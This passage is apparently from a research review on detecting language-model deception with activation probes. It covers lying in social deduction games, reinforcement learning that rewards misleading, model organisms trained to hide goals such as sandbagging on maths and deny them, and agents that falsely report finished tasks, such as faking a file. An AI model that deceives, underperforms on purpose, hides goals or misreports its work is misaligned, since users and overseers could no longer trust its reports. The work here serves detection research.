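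The direction came from explicit instructions, so finding it is weak evidence that players decide for themselves how much to conceal. The steering result suggests that the models could give more guarded clues than they normally did, even when told to be guarded. Karabag and colleagues hypothesise that the models have some internal understanding of how to conceal but fail to judge how their clues affect others.

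Steering towards concealment and steering beliefs may have had different results because concealment steering can act directly on the choice of clue, while steering towards "my opponent has a strong card" helps only if the model then works out what to do about it. The concealment result provides little evidence about lying, because a vague clue contains no false claim.

### Beliefs that agents state during play

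Most agents run on models whose activations outsiders can't read, so researchers can often study only the beliefs an agent states. Those statements can be badly wrong even when the agent is about to act on them. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this in a variant of chess where a player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and the opponent wins by capturing the royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where its opponent's royal piece was.

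When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, the piece was royal in 1 of 62 cases. Four other configurations did better, up to 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the samples were small. The low hit rate alone doesn't show poor reasoning, because players can only capture exposed pieces, which are less likely to be royal, and none of the predictors that Joshi tested reliably beat an even spread of probability over the opponent's pieces. The model's mistake was to be confident with so little evidence.

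In one game, the model reported a 70% chance that the royal piece was on one square, a 20% chance that it was on another, and zero chance that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the royal one. An observer who inferred the model's belief from the winning move would have credited it with knowledge it didn't report and may not have had.

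In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) collected agents' stated beliefs during a seven-player version of Mafia, a social deduction game similar to Werewolf. After each public message, their software copies every living agent's conversation and uses the copy to ask the agent about the other players' roles. The questions and answers never enter the conversation the agent uses to play. In a randomised comparison, the Mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

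In 30 games between DeepSeek agents, those outside the Mafia were appropriately cautious at first, answering "Unknown" to 91.6% of questions about roles in the opening round. By round 2 they correctly identified Mafia members 62.5% of the time, up from 1.5% at the start. But they were overconfident. When they stated a confidence of 80 to 100, their average confidence was 89.6% and their accuracy was 61.4%. In a large batch with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was only 49.0% at a similar level of confidence.

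The top suspect in an agent's answers just before a vote matched its vote in 176 of 204 cases (86%), while random choices would have matched in 23.5%. The answers were therefore probably connected to behaviour, although a model could produce both the answer and the vote from the same recent accusations without any settled view of who was guilty.

It is hard to tell whether the mismatches in the remaining votes are lies. In one game, an agent called Gray privately labelled Logan as Mafia, which was correct, and Bailey as a villager. Gray's next public message ended with a vote for Bailey. This could be deliberate deception, but Gray had little to gain from eliminating a player it took to be innocent. Gray may instead have changed its mind while writing the message, or never had a stable opinion.

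Another agent, Bailey, gave conflicting answers at a single moment, ranking Gray as its top suspect while still labelling Gray a villager with 75% confidence. A researcher judging whether Bailey's later vote against Gray was sincere would reach different conclusions depending on which answer they used.

Repeating the question can reveal some of this instability. Karpov and colleagues froze nine game states and asked for the top suspect five times in each. Pairs of answers from the same state disagreed 46.7% of the time. All the disagreement came from introductions, when agents had almost no evidence, and from the night phase. In each of the two voting states and the one discussion state, all five answers agreed.

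The number of states is small, but the results suggest that repeatedly asking an agent what it believes, with the pressure to lie removed, would be more informative just before a vote than during the introductions.

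## Agents trained to win and models trained to deny

In Among Us, Secret Hitler and The Chameleon, researchers examined the activations of general-purpose models that had the rules in their prompt but no training on the game. An agent that has learned over thousands of games which stories get other players ejected might represent the truth differently, so results from prompted models may not apply to it.

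### What a reward for lying could change

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The simplest method changes the model's weights in proportion to

*R* × ∇ log π(statement | history),

where *R* is the reward, π is the probability the model gave to the statement it made, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the statement more likely. Suppose an impostor in Electrical claims to have been in Medbay, and the others eject somebody else. *R* is positive, so the impostor becomes more likely to give that alibi in similar situations.

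The formula contains no term for what the model represented when it spoke. Several outcomes would therefore earn the same reward:

- The model could keep representing the truth. This would often help it win, because an impostor that keeps track of who saw it in Electrical can pick an alibi that no witness will contradict.

- The model could come to represent the false story as true, at least while speaking. An agent that represents itself as a crewmate during meetings is less likely to let its role slip.

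- The model could learn a reflex, such as naming a room far from the body whenever somebody accuses it, without representing the claim as true or false.

If training had changed the belief, a location probe would read "Medbay" during the speech. If the model had learned a reflex, the probe might still read "Electrical", but a lie detector would have nothing to detect. Training could also leave the belief intact but shift the activations enough that a probe built beforehand stops working, which would look much like a lost belief.

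### A Werewolf player that chooses among proposed lies

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a player without changing its language model. On each turn, GPT-3.5 sorts the earlier statements into likely truths and likely deceptions, guesses everyone's role, and proposes three different things to say. A separate, much smaller network then picks one. Only this network learns from the reward, which is +100 for a win and −100 for a loss, with smaller bonuses for events such as getting a villager voted out.

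In one example, the agent is a werewolf. In its first candidate statement, it falsely claims to be the seer and to have identified Player 1 as a werewolf. In the second, it casts suspicion on Players 2 and 3, and in the third, it says it would rather listen for now. The language model writes the lie, but the small network determines whether the agent says it. A probe on the language model would therefore read the same activations whether the agent tells the lie or discards it.

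Werewolves won 70% of their games with the small network, compared with 61% when the language model chose among its own candidates. The network also raised GPT-4's average win rate from 23% to 35% without retraining, so the skill it had learned did not depend on the internals of GPT-3.5.

Xu and colleagues describe two ways their agents fail. Werewolves sometimes accidentally reveal their role, apparently because they have to reason as a werewolf and speak as a villager right after. They also tell inconsistent lies, such as claiming to be the doctor one day and saying the next day that they have no information from the night. Choosing among several candidates reduces both problems.

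The blurting is modest evidence that the language model still represents its true role as it writes its speech. Training the language model itself could change this. The small network can reject a statement that reveals the role, but a language model trained on the same reward would have to stop producing such statements. It could learn to keep its role out of its speech, or it could learn to represent the role less strongly when it speaks.

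### An Among Us player trained from the inside

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did train the language model, a small one with 1.5 billion parameters. Four crewmates and one impostor play on a small grid of rooms. Between messages in a meeting, the software asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to the true impostor. Adding these probabilities gives a total *B*, and a crewmate's message earns the change it produces:

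reward = *B*(after) − *B*(before).

The impostor's reward for speaking is the opposite, so it gains when *B* falls. Suppose three living crewmates give the true impostor probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, and the impostor then accuses someone else. If the probabilities fall to 40%, 30% and 20%, *B* drops from 1.2 to 0.9 and the impostor earns 0.3. The impostor is therefore rewarded for misleading the others, whether or not its message is false.

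The trained impostors learned to accuse their accusers and to imitate how crewmates talk, and crewmates sometimes believed them. Crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games against impostors trained to beat them.

The crewmates also made things up, even though their reward depended on helping others identify the real impostor. In one printed game, Purple's body is in room (2,0), but a crewmate reports a body in room (1,0) and says that Red killed Blue, who is alive and speaks next. Red is the impostor, and the group ejects him. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether such inventions come from a small model's poor recall or would persist in larger models, so the crewmate may not have represented its claim as false.

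Their most relevant result concerns crewmates trained only to win and finish tasks. Even when training started from a model that could already identify impostors, the model soon lost this ability and voted for every player with equal probability. A correct vote is only weakly connected to winning, because the other crewmates may still vote wrongly. In other runs, crewmates learned to stay silent and eject whoever spoke. This worked almost perfectly against an impostor that didn't know the convention, and the crewmates didn't need to know who had killed whom.

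Training on wins can remove a belief from an agent's behaviour when the reward doesn't depend on that belief. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found something similar with newer models in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. Training on wins alone gave unstable results in most of their games. Rewarding correct guesses about hidden teams in Avalon raised one model's accuracy from about 55% to 78%.

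These results are weaker evidence about an impostor's knowledge of its own role, because the impostor doesn't have to infer its role and needs to know it when deciding whom to kill. The ability that seemed lost might also have remained in the activations without affecting the votes. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sarkar and colleagues report probing their players' activations, so we can't tell from their work whether a trained liar still represents the truth.

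### Models trained to keep a secret

The closest evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 of them from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, covering seven hidden behaviours. One organism treats every user as female, one fabricates citations when asked about AI safety, and one deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English. All of them deny the behaviour when a user asks about it.

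The researchers began with a system prompt describing the behaviour and the denial, and collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then removed the prompt and trained the model to produce the edited answers without it. The secret is therefore in the weights, so a text search of the conversation wouldn't find it, whereas it would find an impostor's role. But these models learned their denials by imitation, while a trained impostor would learn from reward which lies work.

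Cooney and colleagues point out that a model organism may not be lying, because it might have come to believe its false claim or learned to produce it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of earlier organisms with public weights and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

To check their own model organisms, they kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. For instance, the organism that treats users as female reasoned that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing it, then denied it. But the organisms had been trained to write such reasoning, so it could also be rote.

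They therefore tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks that involve the belief without asking about it. For example, a model might translate a sentence into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. These results make a narrow reflex much less likely, although they don't prove that the belief was active during each denial.

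The lie detectors did much worse on these organisms than on models that had been told to lie. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained denials | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
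| Probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because they had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

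Part of the failure comes from the cut-off, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary instruction-following answers. A detector that caught 5% of the lies and passed 99% of the honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it usually ranked lies above honest answers. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so the activations still carried some signal about which answers were lies.

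To separate the effect of training from the effect of the secret itself, the researchers gave an untrained model the original system prompt and tested the gender secrets again. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. The other two detectors also did poorly on it, so training can't explain their failure.

Of the available comparisons, this one comes closest to testing the same lie before and after training, and it suggests that training made the lie harder to detect. Once the secret was in its weights, the model may have represented the falsity of its denial less clearly, or in a form that the probe couldn't read. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

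### Better probes on the same organisms

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested more elaborate probes on seven of these organisms and an eighth of their own. They asked each organism whether it had a hidden goal, either its own or another organism's. The answer "No, I don't have that goal" is a lie if the goal is the organism's own and honest otherwise, so a reader can't tell from the denial alone whether the organism is lying.

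The researchers removed the model organism's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared each probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probes had been trained on the collection of contextual falsehoods described earlier, where the transcript shows that a statement is false, not on the organisms' own lies.

| Organism's secret | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate | AUROC after an example of the behaviour |
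|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider | 0.997 | 94% | 1.000 |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.935 | 50% | 0.977 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.913 | 42% | 0.987 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.913 | 37% | 0.988 |
| Promotes itself | 0.904 | 17% | 0.959 |
| Treats the user as male | 0.830 | 25% | 0.876 |
| Treats the user as female | 0.806 | 48% | 0.927 |
| Underperforms on maths | 0.626 | 5% | 0.927 |

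On most of the organisms, the activations distinguish a false denial from an honest one even when the secret is nowhere in the text. This is fairly good evidence that a model can be trained to deny something without losing its representation of the truth. It also suggests that some of the weak results from Cooney and colleagues were due to the detectors. In a separate comparison, with the organisms' reasoning left in, the median AUROC was 0.94 for the newer probe and 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe, but the two groups also used different test questions and honest examples.

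A high AUROC didn't always make the probe useful in practice. For the self-promoting organism, a cut-off that flagged about 2% of honest answers caught only 17% of the lies.

The probes also did about as well as the much simpler method of asking the organism whether it responded truthfully and measuring how strongly it leans towards "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe. On the two gender organisms, the self-report reached 0.96 and 0.97, far above the probe, so the models evidently contained information about those lies that the probe did not detect.

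The maths organism is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not have believed it had the hidden goal when the conversation contained only a question about that goal. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they first gave it a maths question and left its poor answer in the conversation, which they take as a sign that the example restored the belief.

But the example also gave the probe a new way to tell the lies from the honest denials. The lies now followed a turn in which the organism had misbehaved, while the honest denials followed a turn on another topic, where it had no reason to misbehave. The probe could have detected the earlier misbehaviour, or simply that the denial contradicted the transcript, which is what it had learned to detect.

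There is also evidence that the belief was present without the example. The researchers had kept only lies where the organism's reasoning revealed the goal, and in one such passage the organism writes that it is "trained to underperform on math questions in English". They removed this reasoning before running the probe, so the organism may have represented the goal while writing the denial but not when rereading it. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the same denials without any example, so some of the information was present and a better detector could find it.

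### One denial, two personas

The eighth organism's secret behaviour depends on the last line of its system prompt. If that line says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about renting graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. If it says that the user is on the free tier, the model behaves like the original model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on that tier.

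The model organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free users. When given a secret password, it admitted the goal in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations and 1 of 100 free ones. Without the password, it denied the goal to both groups every time.

The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 99.7%, but its AUROC for the free-tier denials was only 75%. At a cut-off that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe also flagged 2% of the free-tier denials.

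Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal. A persona is a character the model adopts in a given context, with its own habits and possibly its own beliefs. If so, the free-tier denial isn't a lie, and the probe was right not to flag it. The organism's behaviour is consistent with this explanation, since it doesn't promote Bird Labs to free users and, with one exception, doesn't respond to the password.

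Alternatively, the organism may still represent that it promotes Bird Labs to other customers, and the probe may have missed it. The weights are the same on both tiers, and the probe had already missed information about the gender organisms' lies. An AUROC of 75% is well above chance, so the probe detected some difference between these denials and honest ones. That difference could be a weak representation of the belief, or just the topic, because only these denials concern a goal that the organism had been trained on. Asking the original model the same questions would show how much the topic contributes.

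The question is also ambiguous. "I have no hidden goal" is true of how the organism treats a free user but false of the organism as a whole. A researcher could tell it that the user is on the free tier and ask what it would recommend to an enterprise customer. If it named Bird Labs, the free-tier persona would have access to the secret, and its denial would be harder to defend as sincere.

I think the persona explanation is somewhat more likely, because the behaviour changes so completely. If it is right, an impostor trained on thousands of games might develop a similar split. It would plan the killing as an impostor in its private notes, then speak in meetings as a crewmate who doesn't believe it killed anyone. A probe could then identify the agent as an impostor from its notes but not from its alibi. This is speculative, because Hollinsworth and colleagues built the split on purpose, and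 a reward for winning may never produce one.

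## Transfer to other games, models and kinds of lying

Few people need a lie detector for Among Us itself, because the impostor's prompt and the game's log already expose most of its lies. A probe from such a game is useful mainly if it also works somewhere else. It might have to work on ordinary lies, on a different game, on a different model, or on lies that no researcher asked for. Success in one of these directions is weak evidence about the others, and researchers have tested some far more than others:

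| Direction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dishonesty data to a game | Golechha and Garriga-Alonso scored probes trained on instructed dishonesty on Among Us | Near-perfect for roles, weaker for lies |
| A game to ordinary dishonesty | The same study scored Among Us probes on its other datasets | Generally worked, but not on TruthfulQA |
| One game to another | Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on Among Us and Werewolf together | Can't separate the two games |
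| One model to another | The same group reused one set of texts on nine models | Weak on the smallest models |
| Prompted lies to unprompted ones | The same group tested politically sensitive falsehoods | Strong on all but the smallest model |

### Early results outside games

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B in settings unrelated to hidden-role games. One of their two training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, like the RepEng data that later worked on Among Us. The other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

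They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by the same model, which concealed its trading in the insider-trading scenario described earlier and deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in these tests.

Despite these numbers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that probes did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception. One reason to agree is that they set the cut-off on chat unrelated to deception, such as everyday requests for help. An honest trader who reports an illegal tip to a manager uses much of the same vocabulary as a dishonest one, so a probe that flags 1% of everyday chat might flag that honest report much more often.

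Their result also didn't extend to every kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues tried this kind of probe on models trained to deny a secret, and its balanced accuracy was close to chance.

### A training set that includes two games

Hollinsworth and colleagues treated transfer mainly as a problem of too little training data. In October 2026 they released 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each built from a different source or around a different situation. Exactly half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood. Of all the transcripts, 6,464 come from Among Us and 6,692 from Werewolf, together about 8%.

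About three quarters of the transcripts come from families that mostly add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For example, an assistant answers a medical exam question, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. "Yes" is honest if the answer was correct and a lie if it was incorrect, so a probe has to detect something about how the reply relates to the earlier answer and can't succeed by learning which words liars use.

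The other families include conversations where a user badgers a model into abandoning a correct answer, reports that misstate the output of a software tool, and questions about passages from long novels. In the game families, lies and truthful statements are equally common on both sides, so a player's role doesn't predict the label.

A mixed training set like this can't show what the games alone contribute. If the probe detects a lie about politics, it may have learned to do so from the impostors' lies in the games, from medical exam questions, or from both. To find out, a researcher would have to train the same probe with and without the games, using the same number of examples each time, and train another on the games alone.

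The same applies to transfer between games. A direct test would be to train a probe on Among Us and score it on Werewolf, which the released data make fairly easy. This would be demanding, because similar lies conflict with different evidence in the two games. In one Werewolf transcript, a werewolf whose pack has killed on both nights tells the village, "I stayed in my room all night, same as always."

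This alibi resembles the Among Us one about Medbay, except that the werewolf's prompt lists only whom the pack killed, while an impostor's action history lists the rooms it visited. To represent the Werewolf alibi as false, a model has to infer that a killer must have gone out. A probe that had learned to detect a mismatch between two room names would miss this lie.

### Reading more layers and tokens

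Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs that differ in how they combine activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The last column gives each design's number of trainable values for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest models in the study.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it computes a score | Trainable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | The last one | One linear probe per layer, then an average | 25,000 |
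| MLP ensemble | The last one | One small neural network per layer, then an average | 6.3 million |
| Covariance probe | The final question and answer | Averages of compressed activations, and how their parts vary together | 3.2 million |
| Axial probe | The final question and answer | A small transformer that compares tokens, then layers | 7.3 million |

Reading activations at more tokens can help because the evidence of a lie may come before the end of the reply. If an impostor says, "I was in Medbay the whole time, so let's ask orange," the conflict with its action history might be clearest at the word "Medbay". The activation at the last token can carry information from earlier tokens, but the conflict may be missing there because it isn't particularly useful for writing about orange.

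Similarly, a lie about an exam answer and a lie about an agent's own actions might be easiest to detect at different layers. With a probe that uses several layers, the researcher doesn't have to choose the right one in advance.

Averaging across tokens can also lose information about which features occur together. Suppose each token has only two numbers, the first tracking talk about the speaker's location and the second tracking conflict with the prompt. In one reply the tokens are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and in another they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both replies average (0.5, 0.5), so a probe that reads only the average can't distinguish them. The covariance between the two numbers is 0.25 in the first reply and −0.25 in the second, because only the first reply has both features on the same token.

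Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that their probes detected agents doing work that their users had not requested. On this test, the four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and covariance probes reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.89 for the linear ensemble. A simple linear probe may be enough for many models, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

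### More data and larger models

Performance on the same test kept improving as the researchers increased the training set from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. Each smaller sample drew equally from all 28 families, so these results measure the effect of more examples of each kind of lie, not the effect of adding new kinds.

Each model needed its own probe, trained on its activations as it read the same training transcripts. A probe trained on one model could not be used on another, because activations differ between models even in length, from 2,048 numbers in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 8,192 in Nemotron-3 Ultra.

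Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. On the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, changing the wording of the follow-up question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33. With 9 billion parameters or more, the shift was at most 0.06.

A small model may not detect that a reply contradicts something earlier in the conversation, in which case no probe could recover the contradiction. Or it may represent the contradiction in a form that is harder for a probe to read. A failed probe on a small model is therefore poor evidence that training has removed a belief. The Among Us players that Sarkar and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a probe might have failed on them even before training.

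The models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed wrote almost none of the training text. Two of them wrote 3% and 0.7% of the transcripts, and the rest wrote none. The probes therefore learned from models reading other models' lies, a problem that also affected the Phi-4 probes on Among Us. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on lies the probed models had told themselves. The good results on larger models suggest that a model's activations are partly similar when it reads a lie and when it tells one. But the probes usually scored activations from when the model reread its finished answer and a follow-up question, and these may differ from its activations while it was composing the lie.

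### Answers changed by a hint

Hollinsworth and colleagues also wanted falsehoods that a reader couldn't identify from the reply alone. For the exam-question test described earlier, they sampled each hinted question up to 16 times to find one reply that followed the hint and one that kept the model's original answer. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe came close to a perfect ranking, as did the simpler method of measuring which reply the model was more likely to give. The axial and covariance probes consistently outperformed the two that used only the last token.

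It is less clear that the changed answers were lies. An answer key is evidence as well as pressure, so the model may have sincerely decided that its first answer was wrong. Claiming that it would have given the same answer without help would still be false, so the probe may have detected a false claim about what influenced the answer rather than disbelief in the answer. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by telling the model that the key was unreliable and asking it again which answer is correct.

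The test also resembled the training data, although the hint itself was new to the probes. One training family consists of deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the exam collection also used for the hint test. Another contains conversations in which models give in to a user's pressure, which is similar to following the hint.

### Politically sensitive falsehoods

The political test comes closer to spontaneous lying because models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models 90 open-ended questions, many times each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. They labeled answers rated above 90 out of 100 as deceptive and those below 10 as truthful, and discarded the rest.

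All four probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The prompt didn't contain an instruction to lie, so the probes can't have succeeded by recognising one. This is an advantage over most of the evidence from games, where a prompt usually assigns a deceptive role.

It is harder to establish whether the models believed their answers were false. A model that sometimes answers truthfully can produce the truth, but it might have learned both accounts in training and switch between them without treating either as a lie. A probe could also detect the style of an official statement rather than lying. Discarding the intermediate answers makes the task easier, since those presumably include the half-truths and evasions that are hardest to classify.

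Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer of these falsehoods, and that the probes still detected the ones that remained. This combination would be convenient for developers, but false alarms matter more when falsehoods are rarer.

### When the type of lie changes

The July 2026 study by Moustafa and colleagues had less encouraging results. Besides comparing dense activations with sparse features, they tested how transfer depends on layer depth and the type of lie in the training data. They trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, at layers about a fifth and two thirds of the way through. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression. The last column shows a probe trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half, at the later layer.

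| Lies in the test set | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The later layer was better for the first two kinds of lie and worse for the third, so a layer chosen using one kind might be a poor choice for another. As with Gemma, the activations contained far more information about the lies than the transferred probes used, and the reversed ranking on denials of hazardous knowledge appeared at both layers.

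Moustafa and colleagues also varied the type of lie used for training, comparing fabrications, exaggerations and omissions from the DolusChat dataset. At the early layer, training on fabrications worked best for wrong answers to hazardous questions, while training on omissions worked best for denials of hazardous knowledge. At the later layer, training on omissions worked best for both. A mixture of all three was never best.

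The comparison covers two depths and one kind of probe and includes no significance tests, so the exact order of the types may be unreliable. The larger differences are more credible, and they matter for games because impostors mostly mislead without stating a falsehood. A probe trained on outright fabrications may therefore be learning from the rarest kind of deception in the game.

Broader training data could explain much of why Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded with 28 families when Moustafa and colleagues got poor results from mixing types. Moustafa and colleagues drew only 1,000 examples from DolusChat, while Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset contains 8,000 transcripts based on DolusChat and another 8,000 in which models hide hazardous knowledge. The probes trained on the larger dataset were therefore trained on the lies that reversed the earlier probes' rankings. This is a sensible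 way to build a detector, but a probe trained on almost every known kind of lie may still fail on a new one.

### Agents that misreport their work

Agents can also lie to users about the result of a job they were given. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents 477 tasks in simulated versions of everyday applications, each with some pressure that could lead the agent to misreport. In one task, an agent had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

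These agents lied differently from the impostors that Milkowski and Weninger studied, who mostly equivocated. Zhang and colleagues classified 414 deceptive runs across nine models and found 343 outright falsifications (83%) and two equivocations. The studies used different judges and definitions, and one counted single utterances while the other counted whole runs, but such a large gap probably reflects a real difference. One possible reason is that an impostor can stay vague in a meeting, while a user who has requested a refund expects to hear whether it went through.

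Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe for falsification and tested it on 332 runs by Google's Gemini, 37 of them falsifying. Its AUROC was high, at 0.979, but at a cut-off that flagged 1% of neutral turns it caught only 7 of the 37 falsifying runs (18.9%). It caught 21 (56.8%) at a 2% cut-off and all 37 at 5%. Many of the falsifying runs evidently scored close to the cut-off, so a small error in setting it could greatly change how many lies the probe catches.

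Also, the false-alarm rate is set per turn, while the catch rate is measured per run, and runs average 16 turns. An honest agent therefore has several chances to trigger an alarm during a run, so more than 2% of honest runs might do so.

If the AUROC was computed from the same run scores, it limits how many honest runs the probe could have flagged at the 2% setting. The probe missed 43.2% of the falsifying runs at that setting, and any honest run it flagged must have scored higher than all of those. An AUROC of 0.979 means that when each honest run is paired with each falsifying run, the honest run scores higher in only 2.1% of pairs. The probe therefore can't have flagged more than 0.021 / 0.432, or about 5%, of the honest runs.

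### Whose knowledge the probe measures

Because Gemini's internals are closed to outside researchers, in this test Zhang and colleagues fed the finished transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations as it read them.

Suppose Gemini reports that it deleted a batch of emails, but the tool's output shows that every deletion failed. When GLM reads both, its activations may register the contradiction, but they would register the same contradiction if Gemini had misread the output. The probe measures GLM's representation of the transcript, so it provides no direct evidence of whether Gemini lied or made a mistake.

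The method would also miss any lie that depends on knowledge outside the transcript, such as a denial of a hidden goal that Gemini had learned in training. It is closer to asking a second language model to check the transcript than to reading the liar's own activations. It could still be useful, because a company could apply it to agents whose developers keep the weights private, and a probe on a small open model may cost less than a large model that reasons about every transcript.

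Testing whether an impostor still represents its true location while giving an alibi requires the impostor's own activations. Phi-4 only read the Among Us turns that Llama wrote, so its activations on those turns can't be used to answer this question.

### Rare lies and false alarms

When lies are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if its false-positive rate is much lower than the 5% in the earlier example. Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 statements are lies, and that a detector catches half of them while flagging 1% of the 9,900 honest statements. It catches 50 lies and raises 99 false alarms, so only about a third of its 149 flags are correct.

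In general, if *p* is the share of statements that are lies, *r* the share of lies caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If half of the 10,000 statements were lies, the same detector would catch 2,500 of them and raise 50 false alarms, so 98% of its flags would be correct. Test sets with equal numbers of lies and honest statements are convenient for comparing probes, but they greatly overstate how reliable a detector's flags would be where lies are rare. If only 1% of the statements were lies, the detector could flag only about 5 of the 9,900 honest ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, for nine out of ten flags to be correct.

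The 99 false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only sends a statement to a second check that takes more work, but probably not if it shuts down an agent or ejects a player.

### How games differ from other settings

Lying is usually an accepted part of a hidden-role game. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with delegated work, where a user relies on the agent's report and a false one is a breach of trust. A model trained to be honest may represent the two situations differently. If a probe partly detects that the model is breaking a norm, it could detect false reports to users but miss bluffs in Werewolf. A probe trained on bluffs could also miss breaches of trust.

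Researchers could test whether permission to lie affects a probe's output by comparing a model's activations during the same false claim with and without a ban on lying. Secret Hitler doesn't depend on that permission, since models still lied in DeLeeuw and colleagues' version, which officially forbade lying in speeches.

Games also assign the liar a role, so the agent doesn't have to form its own reason to deceive. An agent that hides a failed refund usually hasn't been given a deceptive role. It may have gradually begun to lie after several failed attempts, perhaps without ever representing itself as deceptive. A probe that relies on the representation of a deceptive role would then have little to detect.

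Popular games such as Werewolf appear in training data, which makes an agent more likely to repeat a stock denial it learned there. Disguising the game, as the investment-firm version of The Chameleon does, could reduce this problem in tests of lie detectors. The rules of a game also define winning, whereas outside games an agent may have to work out for itself who is listening, what they already know, and whether a false report would help.

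Finally, a lie told in a game matters only until the game ends. An Among Us impostor has to maintain its alibi for a few rounds of discussion, and it can look up the truth in its prompt each time it speaks. A model that hides a goal from its developers might have to keep its story consistent across thousands of separate conversations, many of which contain no trace of the earlier lies. Its knowledge of the truth would have to come from its weights or from stored notes.
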